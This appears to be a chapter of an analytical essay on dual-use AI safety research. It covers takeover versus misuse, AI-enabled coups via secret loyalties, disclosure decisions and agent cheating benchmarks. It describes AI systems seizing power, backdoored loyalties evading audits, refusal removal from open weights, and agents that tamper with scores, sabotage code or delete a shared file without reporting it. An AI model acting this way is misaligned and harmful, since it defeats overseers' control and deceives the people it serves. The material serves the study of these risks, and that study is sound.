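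### The trade-off between takeover and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply a similar argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They start from an apparent dilemma:

1. An AGI that doesn't share its developers' goals is likely to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. If it is capable enough, it could take control from humanity.
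2. An AGI that does share its controllers' goals gives them that same power. They could use it to dominate everyone else.
3. Alignment therefore reduces the risk of takeover but raises the risk of misuse, since nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that the first step is uncertain. An AGI might have limited goals it can fully achieve, or act on habits that apply only in certain situations. Either would give it less reason to seek extreme power. They still consider the risk of takeover substantial.

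They also deny that the second step is true by definition, because whether a perfectly aligned AGI is open to misuse depends on whose goals it serves. Some philosophers have argued that it must be open to misuse because it does whatever its operators want. But if it gave proper weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, no group would be left out for its controllers to exploit.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A partially aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable for someone to use in an elaborate plot. Or it might follow instructions well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still be likely to turn on its controllers later.

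A statically aligned system keeps the goals its controllers had at one moment, while a dynamically aligned system follows their goals as they change. Suppose a president who respects term limits obtains an AGI, then decides to stay in office illegally. A statically aligned AGI would still respect the limits, while a dynamically aligned one would help the president break them. But the static system would also ignore the president's later attempts to correct a genuine mistake, so it carries more risk of AI takeover.

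Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure whether current methods produce the dynamic or the static kind. A model trained to follow any instruction looks dynamic, while one trained on a fixed set of preferences looks more static.

They therefore call the trade-off contingent, meaning it depends on the techniques people use and the society they use them in. They think it probably exists for current techniques. Feedback training and steering give fine control over a model's behaviour, and anyone with enough access can use them again to replace the original goals. For example, someone could make an AGI that had served everyone serve only one person.

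Even an unavoidable trade-off might be worth accepting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 2% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 11% to 7%. If misuse rose to 12% instead, the total would be 14%, and the technique would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but a funder who looks only at takeover will overlook the added risk of misuse.

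### Approaches that might escape the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest looking for methods that lower takeover risk without giving anyone finer control. One candidate is robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. It makes jailbreaks harder and doesn't by itself change the system's goals. But it would also help a censor, because citizens would find it harder to get round a more robust model's refusals. Robustness therefore protects against misuse by users much better than against misuse by developers or states.

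Another candidate is AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system in case it is working against its operators. Such methods could also track who uses a system and for what, but a repressive government might want those records too.

Social measures may avoid the trade-off more easily. Slowing a race between companies or countries would leave more time to prevent both dangers, and so would requiring outsiders to assess a system before its release. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want safety tests to cover misuse by a system's own designers and by anyone who steals it. Publishing a powerful model's weights is less clearly helpful, because it stops a few people from monopolising the model but lets many more misuse it.

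### Models that resist their own developers

An AGI could also be trained to resist misuse by anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a highly capable system with this goal would usually succeed. But customers may not want an assistant that defies them, and the goal conflicts with corrigibility, people's ability to correct or redirect a system. Many safety researchers want corrigibility because a system's initial goals may be wrong.

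In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them both to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately and to avoid undermining legitimate efforts to oversee and correct them. A Claude model could therefore refuse an order from an executive who was plotting a coup, but would have little protection if the executive could secretly retrain it.

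Today's models resist such requests unevenly. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios, such as designing a system to identify protest organisers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with about half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software with an obviously repressive purpose, all five complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgements.

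Hall points out that talking to the public version of a model can't show what someone with the power to change it could do. The results are therefore most relevant to officials and employees with ordinary access. A refusal might be a real obstacle for them, though an official could apparently avoid it by splitting a project into dull programming tasks.

A model that refuses a government's orders still follows rules that somebody at a company chose, so resistance also raises the question of who decides what is legitimate. When Anthropic ruled out uses involving mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the US military. Hall takes seriously the worry that private companies could overrule elected governments.

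A general habit of refusing doesn't reliably protect people from those in power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help users get round rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Developers also worry about models that act too independently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes alignment failures including assisting fraud and sabotaging code. Training a model to resist misuse without making it too independent requires teaching it to judge particular cases well, which is harder than teaching obedience or refusal.

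### Using obedient AI to seize power

Coups usually need the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan or stay at home. Tom Davidson, who also worked on compute-equivalent gains, and two co-authors argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI systems able to replace these people could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three routes:

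- A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone.
- People at an AI company build systems with secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

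Alignment research matters most for the first two routes, which require a system that reliably serves one person. The third depends more on who has access to the strongest systems, so even a perfect method for detecting secret loyalties would not prevent it.

The proposed safeguards mostly aim to stop any small group from controlling powerful AI alone. Developers would set and enforce rules against misuse, including by their own leaders, and let auditors look for secret loyalties. They would also share their strongest systems with several independent organisations. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

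Audits may be the hardest of these to carry out. A system with a secret loyalty could behave normally in every test unless it received a particular signal, and the people who built it might help design the tests. Interpretability could eventually reveal a loyalty that behavioural tests miss, although a developer who knew which probes the auditors used could train the system to evade them. Auditors would probably also need records of the training data and of every later change to the model. Requiring several people to approve such changes would make a secret loyalty harder to introduce.

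A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt would also make it easier for AI to take over. The plotters would have to rely on their AI systems to seize power, and they couldn't easily have other people check those systems. If the systems were less loyal than they seemed, the plotters might hand power to the AI. Misuse could then lead to takeover, so safeguards that keep more people involved in controlling AI would reduce both risks.

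## Deciding whether, when and to whom to publish

Researchers who discover a technique that censors, criminals or competitors could use have some control over how it spreads. They can publish everything, publish part of it, wait, or tell only certain people. They can usually release more later, but they can't take back what they have already shared, because nobody can delete every copy of a program or make readers forget a paper.

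### From full release to silence

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full release of the paper, code, data and any weights | Scrutiny by other researchers, and quick use by defenders with few resources | Attackers with little skill get a working tool |
| A paper without code or data | Open criticism of the idea, while unskilled attackers lack a tool | Others struggle to check the results, and someone may soon publish a replacement for the code |
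| Delay | Time to prepare a defence | Outside defenders stay ignorant, and the delay is wasted if nobody uses it |
| Private notice to those affected | A head start for the people who can fix the problem | The public can't tell whether they acted, and the researcher may not know everyone who should hear |
| Access for vetted researchers | Outside checks on work too dangerous for general release | Vetting takes staff and favours people with connections, and one leak can defeat it |
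| Silence | Secrecy from anyone who couldn't make the discovery alone | Defenders get nothing, other teams repeat the work, and nobody corrects its mistakes |

Researchers often combine these choices. People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first, wait for a fix, and then publish.

Different parts of a release also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights matter to people who can't afford to train the model. Leaving out the code therefore keeps a method from the least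 skilled attackers, but often only until others read the paper and write easier tools, as when a programmer turned refusal ablation into a one-command tool.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for deciding whether publishing a result would, on balance, increase or reduce its misuse. It comes down to two sets of questions. About attackers, a researcher should ask:

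- Would they get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other?
- Would they read and understand the publication, and do they have everything else they would need?
- Could they turn a defence into an attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it?

About defenders, the questions are:

- Did they already know of the danger? A warning adds little if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.
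- Would publication lead more people to work on a solution, and is an effective one possible?
- Could the solution reach everyone who needs it at a tolerable cost?

For software flaws, the answers to the last two questions make a reasonable case for publishing once the maker has had time to respond. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw themselves.

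Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key that fits one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can be just as hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

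Shevlane and Dafoe did not consider flaws in open-weight models, but their framework applies well to them. If researchers find a way around a closed model's refusals, the developer can update its filters for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but the old copies keep the flaw. And unlike ordinary software users, people who download a model to remove its refusals don't want the flaw patched. Publishing a weakness in open-weight models can therefore only protect future models or persuade developers not to release some of them.

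Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish, because they deliberately left out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing. They also considered only deliberate misuse in detail. A paper that makes every developer's models more capable may give no particular help to an attacker, so a safety researcher has to assess the effect on capabilities separately.

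One of Shevlane and Dafoe's rules is that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The rule excludes an argument researchers often use, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. This conflicts with the usual way of estimating counterfactual effects, but their reason is that a field in which everyone relies on the argument will publish everything. The rule suits a conference or a large laboratory, whose decisions set an example. It is less convincing for a single researcher who knows that a rival's paper is due next month, because not publishing would achieve almost nothing.

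### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. OpenAI described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. It then published larger versions in steps, which it called "staged release", and released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019.

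Critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting much longer. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, so that researchers could study the threat and develop detectors. The team published the code and at first gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, but released them to everyone several months later.

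The students' copy showed that withholding weights could not keep such a model out of circulation for long, but not that the delay was useless. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that critics shouldn't look only at the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less computing power and expertise. Rebuilding a model from a published paper is also much easier than having the original idea.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This only weakly supports either side, because the delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing. Staged release later became an accepted practice. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI decided in September 2026 to release its Astra model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access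 to the model's strongest hacking abilities, because it had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Since OpenAI keeps Astra's weights, it can adjust or withdraw that access, which it could not do after publishing GPT-2's weights.

### Secrecy among alignment researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, went much further in November 2018, when it announced that most new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Researchers would need a specific reason to publish a result. MIRI worried that a better understanding of AI could help people build dangerous systems sooner. It also wanted its staff to be able to think freely without working out whether each idea was safe to share.

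At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme behind this policy had largely failed. Secrecy may not have been the cause, since ambitious research often fails in the open too. But it prevented outsiders from pointing out mistakes during the work and from learning much from them afterwards. The policy may also have kept useful ideas from capabilities researchers, though a programme that failed by its own standards probably produced fewer of them.

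Conjecture, an alignment company in London, tried to turn such caution into rules. It published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022 and invited other organisations to use it. An infohazard is information that could cause harm if it spread, and Conjecture was particularly concerned about information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Keeping information private by default is meant to give people time to think, and they can still publish it later if they decide it is harmless.

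The policy relied mostly on reputation. Conjecture warned that anyone who leaked agreed secrets would find their reputation "forever tarnished", and thought this was enough because alignment was a small field. That threat becomes a weaker deterrent as a field grows and people can find work with employers who have never heard of the leak. One reader complained that the document mostly described a process and gave little help in deciding whether a particular idea was dangerous. The policy's effect is hard to judge from outside because a successfully kept secret leaves no public evidence.

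People with different views of AI risk will disagree about which information is dangerous to share. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers withhold anything a colleague considers hazardous, even if they disagree with that colleague. If everyone instead follows only their own judgement, either dangerous ideas leak or people stop sharing outside their own group. But taken literally, the proposal gives the most worried person a veto, so it works better as a reason to consult that person before publishing than as a binding rule.

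Biosecurity researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's work in that field, describes a self-reinforcing reticence that drives people away from important discussions. It suggests a manual with clear examples of hazardous information, a trusted person whom newcomers can text with questions, and a secure online forum with controlled membership. These measures wouldn't stop a determined leaker, but they could help newcomers who might otherwise avoid the whole subject because they can't tell what is dangerous.

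### The argument over interpretability

Interpretability researchers also debated this in 2023. New network designs had recently drawn on research into induction heads, and some people saw this as a reason to keep most good interpretability work private. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, called for keeping research closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares accepted that openness might still be the better choice but wanted the field to acknowledge the trade-off. One proposal was to share results freely among people from several organisations who had promised not to use them to build more capable systems.

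Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, found no answer that would suit every project. They recommended comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it could help capabilities. Researchers would first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish everything else widely. This is sensible, but it requires researchers to predict what strangers will do with an idea, which is hard. Before publishing the work on induction heads, for example, researchers would have had to foresee that others would use a related test to design new kinds of network.

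A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought that interpretability research needed no special caution. In the commenter's view, researchers in any field have a reason to hold back a result if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities, but without that suspicion there is little reason to assume that interpretability research is unusually likely to do so.

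The field has mostly continued to publish. Goodfire, for instance, openly described how it used probes as a cheap source of rewards. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's process, a result like that might have gone to trusted readers first. So far, the evidence supports the commenter's view better than a general policy of secrecy. Even the best-known case, the designs that drew on the induction head research, brought only modest savings in training compute. A more powerful method could change that assessment, and cheap rewards could plausibly be one.

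### What conferences ask for

Laboratories can test a discovery's consequences before announcing it, but many academic researchers are first formally asked about misuse when they submit a paper. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. It replaced this requirement with a checklist in 2021. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected and analysed the 2020 statements in a 2022 paper. They found many of them superficial and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

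ICML also requires an impact statement, but its instructions supply a stock sentence for authors whose work has only the usual consequences of machine-learning research. This saves time for someone who has proved a minor theorem, but a reviewer can't tell whether an author thought about misuse and found no risk or just copied the sentence. Ball and Hackemann, who presented their warning about censorship at ICML in 2026, called for "genuine researcher reflection" on how others could misuse alignment methods.

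Authors also write the statement late, when they have finished the work, want credit for it, and may already have shared drafts with colleagues. A funder or laboratory can ask the same questions at the start, when the project is much easier to change. It could also ask for specific answers about who would gain from the result, whether they would have found it anyway, and who could do something about it. A reviewer can challenge specific answers far more easily than a general remark about benefits and risks.

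### The cryptography findings of 2026

A 2026 dispute over code-breaking involved most of these choices. Researchers doing ordinary safety work, testing models before release, found something that attackers would want, although the dispute didn't concern an alignment technique.

Anthropic had already published some results of this kind. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did defenders little harm and showed them which designs to avoid. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world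 was still choosing its next generation of encryption.

Later findings were more serious. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China might steal the work and finish it.

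VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. Reuters' sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three had done so at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. Anthropic had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

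On December 2, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that was one of the eight. Prince confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed, without saying by whom, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve encryption was affected. Most secure connections have relied on these two older families of methods.

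Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in their own account that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

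That view came from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but not slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so stopping those attempts would remove the reason to trust it. We also can't assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

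Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the disclosure decision is fairly clear. Defenders needed to know that they should change their encryption, but not how the attack worked. Because a replacement already existed, a warning without the method could provide most of the benefit. But replacing encryption is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and many organisations have fewer experts. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. New encryption can't protect data they have already copied, just as releasing a safer model can't change existing copies of the old one.

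The warning also had drawbacks. It gave attackers a rough idea of where to look, and the public had to take the danger on trust. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value. Saying nothing would have avoided these problems but left most organisations with no reason to hurry.

Whether to pause the research is a harder question. The argument for a pause is strongest if the companies can't protect what they find, because stealing an unfinished attack from their computers might be easier than inventing one. But a pause also gives other countries, which have capable mathematicians and AI models of their own, time to catch up. A temporary pause to improve security and start replacing vulnerable encryption seems easier to defend than an indefinite one.

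The NSA was reportedly considering broader rules, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users could ask of models, and a first look at any significant finding. According to The Jerusalem Post, a clearance requirement would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that others in the industry and independent experts objected that research controls would harm national security.

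Showing a code-breaking agency the finding before publication would give early warning to people with the skill to assess it, but the agency could quietly exploit the weakness instead of helping to fix it. Private notice works best when the recipient wants the flaw fixed, which isn't guaranteed here. Notifying an independent body at the same time would reduce this problem, though the finding could leak from there too.

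### Working through the refusal finding

The same reasoning applies to the discovery that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction, which made refusals easy to remove from open-weight models. Suppose its discoverers had not yet published and wanted to estimate the consequences. They could calculate

net value = (*T*_d × *p* × *b*) − (*T*_a × *h*)

Here *T*_d is the number of months defenders would have taken to learn of the weakness without publication, and *T*_a is the same for attackers. *p* is the chance that developers respond usefully, *b* is the harm they would prevent each month if they did, and *h* is the misuse that publication adds each month. Not publishing has a value of zero.

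The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose both sides would have learned of the weakness after 12 months without publication. Suppose also that publication adds 10 units of harm a month and has a 20% chance of leading to a useful response, which would prevent 40 units a month.

| Assumption | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 96 | 120 | −24 |
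| Both sides would learn after 6 months | 48 | 60 | −12 |
| Both sides would learn after 24 months | 192 | 240 | −48 |
| 40% chance of a useful response | 192 | 120 | +72 |
| Publication adds 5 units of harm a month | 96 | 60 | +36 |
| Attackers would learn after 6 months, defenders after 12 | 96 | 60 | +36 |
| Attackers would learn after 24 months, defenders after 12 | 96 | 240 | −144 |

If attackers and defenders would otherwise discover the method at the same time, how soon that happens affects how much is at stake, but not whether to publish. The argument that "someone will find it soon anyway" therefore makes the decision less important without favoring publication. The answer can change if one side would have learned of the method much sooner than the other. For example, if criminals were already sharing it privately, publication would mostly help defenders.

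If the times are equal, publishing is better than silence whenever *p* × *b* is greater than *h*. With the starting numbers, this requires more than a 25% chance that developers respond. Authors are likely to overestimate this chance, because they know how important their warning is and may not know how little time a developer has before its next release.

Doing better than silence is also not enough to justify publication, because the discoverers could instead privately warn the main developers of open-weight models. Even if a private warning had a 5% chance of producing a useful response, its value would be 12 × 0.05 × 40 = 24, with no added misuse unless someone leaked it. A 10% chance of an immediate leak would reduce this to 12. Ignoring leaks, publication would need more than a 30% chance of a useful response to do better than the private warning.

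Events after the real publication suggest that the chance of a response and the added misuse were both lower than in the starting numbers. Few developers seem to have acted on the warning, and the one-command tool probably did more than the paper to spread altered models. If the paper itself added only 1 unit of harm a month, publishing would be better than silence when the chance of a response was above 2.5%, and better than the private warning when it was above 7.5%.

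On those assumptions, publishing the paper was reasonable, but the case for releasing an easy-to-use tool is much weaker. Developers could learn from the paper that their refusals were fragile, so the tool added little to the warning, and it gave the method to people who couldn't have used it before. Some of them had legitimate uses, such as research or military training, but researchers who find a similar weakness could serve many of these people by sharing the code with those who ask and explain why they need it.

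## Estimating the net effect across the field

The reasoning for a single paper also applies to safety research as a whole, which may protect people from powerful AI but may also make it arrive sooner. Nobody can measure the net effect directly, but there is evidence about parts of it, and a simple model shows which parts matter most.

### Differential progress as a ratio

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. He wanted defences against nanotechnology, for example, to be in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research policy. Among the technologies to speed up, they included those that make a risky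 technology safer, defend against it or replace it.

The principle is harder to apply to alignment, because the protective technology and the dangerous one are often parts of the same system. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that RLHF is both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, so it's a mistake to ask which one it is. The better criticism is that RLHF improved safety too little for the time it used up. It helps a lot with the alignment that companies need to sell products, but much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

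Suppose a project contributes *s* units of useful safety work and brings dangerous AI forward by *t* months. Its ratio is *s*/*t*. To find out whether the project helps overall, we also need *r*, the amount of safety work that everyone else would have done in each lost month:

net effect = *s* − *r* × *t*

The project helps if *s*/*t* is greater than *r*. So two people can agree about what a technique does and still disagree about whether it helps, because they have different views of how safety research makes progress.

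In an example with invented numbers, dangerous AI is 60 months away. Researchers have only weak models to study for the first 48 months and strong ones for the last 12. A technique contributes 3 units of safety work but brings dangerous AI 2 months closer, so its ratio is 1.5 units per month lost.

| What safety research mostly needs | Work per month with weak models | Work per month with strong models | Total without the technique | Total if it shortens the weak-model period | Total if it shortens the strong-model period |
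|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 | 2 | 120 | 119 | 119 |
| Better models to study | 0.5 | 8 | 120 | 122 | 107 |

If progress in safety research depends mostly on time, the technique does slightly more harm than good. If it depends mostly on better models, the technique helps, but only when it makes those models available sooner. Losing two months shortly before AI becomes dangerous would do far more harm, because researchers get the most done then. People who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research in that period have even more reason to avoid losing those months.

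The model treats all safety work as interchangeable, which Nate Soares disputes in *A note about differential technological development*. Soares imagines that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 belong to four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. A technique could save much of the shared work and still leave too little time for the long projects. This would be a strong objection if alignment contains such projects, but nobody has shown that it does. Early research on debate had the opposite problem, since it had to wait for much larger models.

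A commenter on Soares's note warned that this kind of reasoning can support any conclusion, because most of the ways a project might help haven't happened yet. Researchers will prefer the conclusion that their own work is good. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* describes this happening inside AI companies, where people look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. It predicts that researchers who have many ideas and drop them easily will do better than those attached to one big idea. A funder can reduce the problem by asking for estimates of *s*, *t* and *r* before the work begins, when the applicant has less to defend.

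### What headcounts and citations can show

The size of the safety field gives a rough idea of how large its side effects could be. According to one estimate, if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. By the same reasoning, even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would partly duplicate each other's work and because progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so their effect should be smaller. At a 1% speedup, ten years of safety research would bring powerful AI forward by about five weeks.

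These percentages are guesses at an average, and a single technique could be far from it. For example, estimates for RLHF alone are disputed and range from days to about two months.

People also use headcounts to defend programmes that train new safety researchers, some of whom end up working on capabilities. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 500 people to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The actual split among trainees seems to favour safety much more than this. Among former participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, 49% described themselves as working on alignment or control, another 29% as doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% as working on capabilities.

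But a better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The 500 extra capabilities researchers would still make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and if safety research mostly needs time, the new safety researchers might not make up for the time lost. The MATS figures also depend on what people count as alignment.

Citations seem more objective, since they show capabilities researchers using particular safety papers, but they can overstate or understate those papers' effect. The designers of the H3 network drew on research into induction heads, but most of their best model's advantage over a transformer came from elsewhere. A citation count would record the connection without showing how small its effect was.

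Other influences leave no citations. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes several in *What just happened?* (2026). One came from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. Some researchers joined it because they hoped a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Researchers also took knowledge with them when they changed labs. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, urged colleagues there to take language models more seriously, and in 2020 helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. A citation is therefore a reason to examine a case more closely, but the absence of citations is only weak evidence that a project had no effect.

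Ngo's history also suggests that the largest effects came when researchers deliberately built more capable systems and gave safety as a reason. Amodei led the work to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, and one of his arguments was that safety research needed stronger models. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

Some people who think safety research has had small side effects agree with part of this. One defender of RLHF wrote that if people concerned about safety had sped up AI, it was almost entirely through efforts like GPT-3, which they knew would advance capabilities. Funders should therefore be much more sceptical of proposals to build a stronger system to study than of proposals to study an existing one.

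Ngo also criticises a common justification for building such systems early. Its supporters say that progress held back now would arrive later in a more dangerous burst, once companies applied all their spare computing power or money at once. They also say that speeding up one part of AI development does less harm because some other part will still limit the pace. But safety researchers have used this argument to justify better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, and if they speed up everything, little will be left to limit the pace.

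This is a good objection to using the argument freely, though it doesn't show that every use was wrong. Ngo doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. Anyone who blames the safety movement for the existence of today's leading laboratories should also credit it with whatever those laboratories have done for safety.

### Whether models behave better as they improve

If safety research is keeping up with capabilities, newer models should behave at least as well as older ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with a score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent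 that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

The results, published in December 2026, cover 20 models and 25 scenarios. These are some of them:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
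| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The model that cheated least is also one of the most capable, so high ability doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. The two Gemini 4 models cheated much less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is encouraging, although the three may differ in size and purpose as well as age. Progress at one company doesn't automatically reach the others. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, while several open-weight models were among those that cheated most.

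The table can't show why the rates differ, because it doesn't compare copies of the same model trained with and without a particular technique. It also contains nothing about time. A technique that cut cheating to 0.8% might have made agents so dependable that companies invested far more in them, but the cheating rate would be the same whether or not that happened.

Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed less improvement. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from hacking tests in which each model had 475 attempts. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of attempts, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so the rate hardly changed across three successive OpenAI models. We can't compare these rates with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ.

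AISI concluded that a model's tendency to cheat depends substantially on how its developer trained it, including the alignment training, and not just on its ability (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). That fits the large differences between companies in other safety tests. But even if the rate of cheating stays steady, the harm from each incident could rise, because a more skilled model may cheat more effectively, as CyberScoop points out.

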